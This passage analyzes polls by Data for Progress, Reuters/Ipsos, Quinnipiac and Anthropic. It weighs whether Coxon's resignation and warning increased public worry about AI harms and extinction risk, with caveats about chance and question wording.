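Coxon resigned the day before Data for Progress published its results, so its poll shows that many voters supported a pause before his warning could have influenced them. The later polls might have captured some effect. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm, and 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That three-point rise could easily be chance, or other events could explain it. For example, company leaders had publicly called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents said they had followed that news.

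Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Anthropic's survey nine or ten months earlier, 27% of people named a rogue AI destroying civilization among their fears, making it the least common fear in the survey. The difference is not good evidence that Coxon raised concern, because Quinnipiac asked about this danger alone, while Anthropic's respondents chose from a list that included losing jobs and losing the ability to think for themselves.

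Comparing answers to the same question is more informative. In late September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question was about daily life, so Coxon may still have made people more worried about extinction. Or he may mainly have drawn attention to a fear that many people already had. Hindustan Times reports that Patrece Lucas, a mental health counselor in Detroit, sent his CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her that people trust AI too much, and others thought she was "the weird friend".
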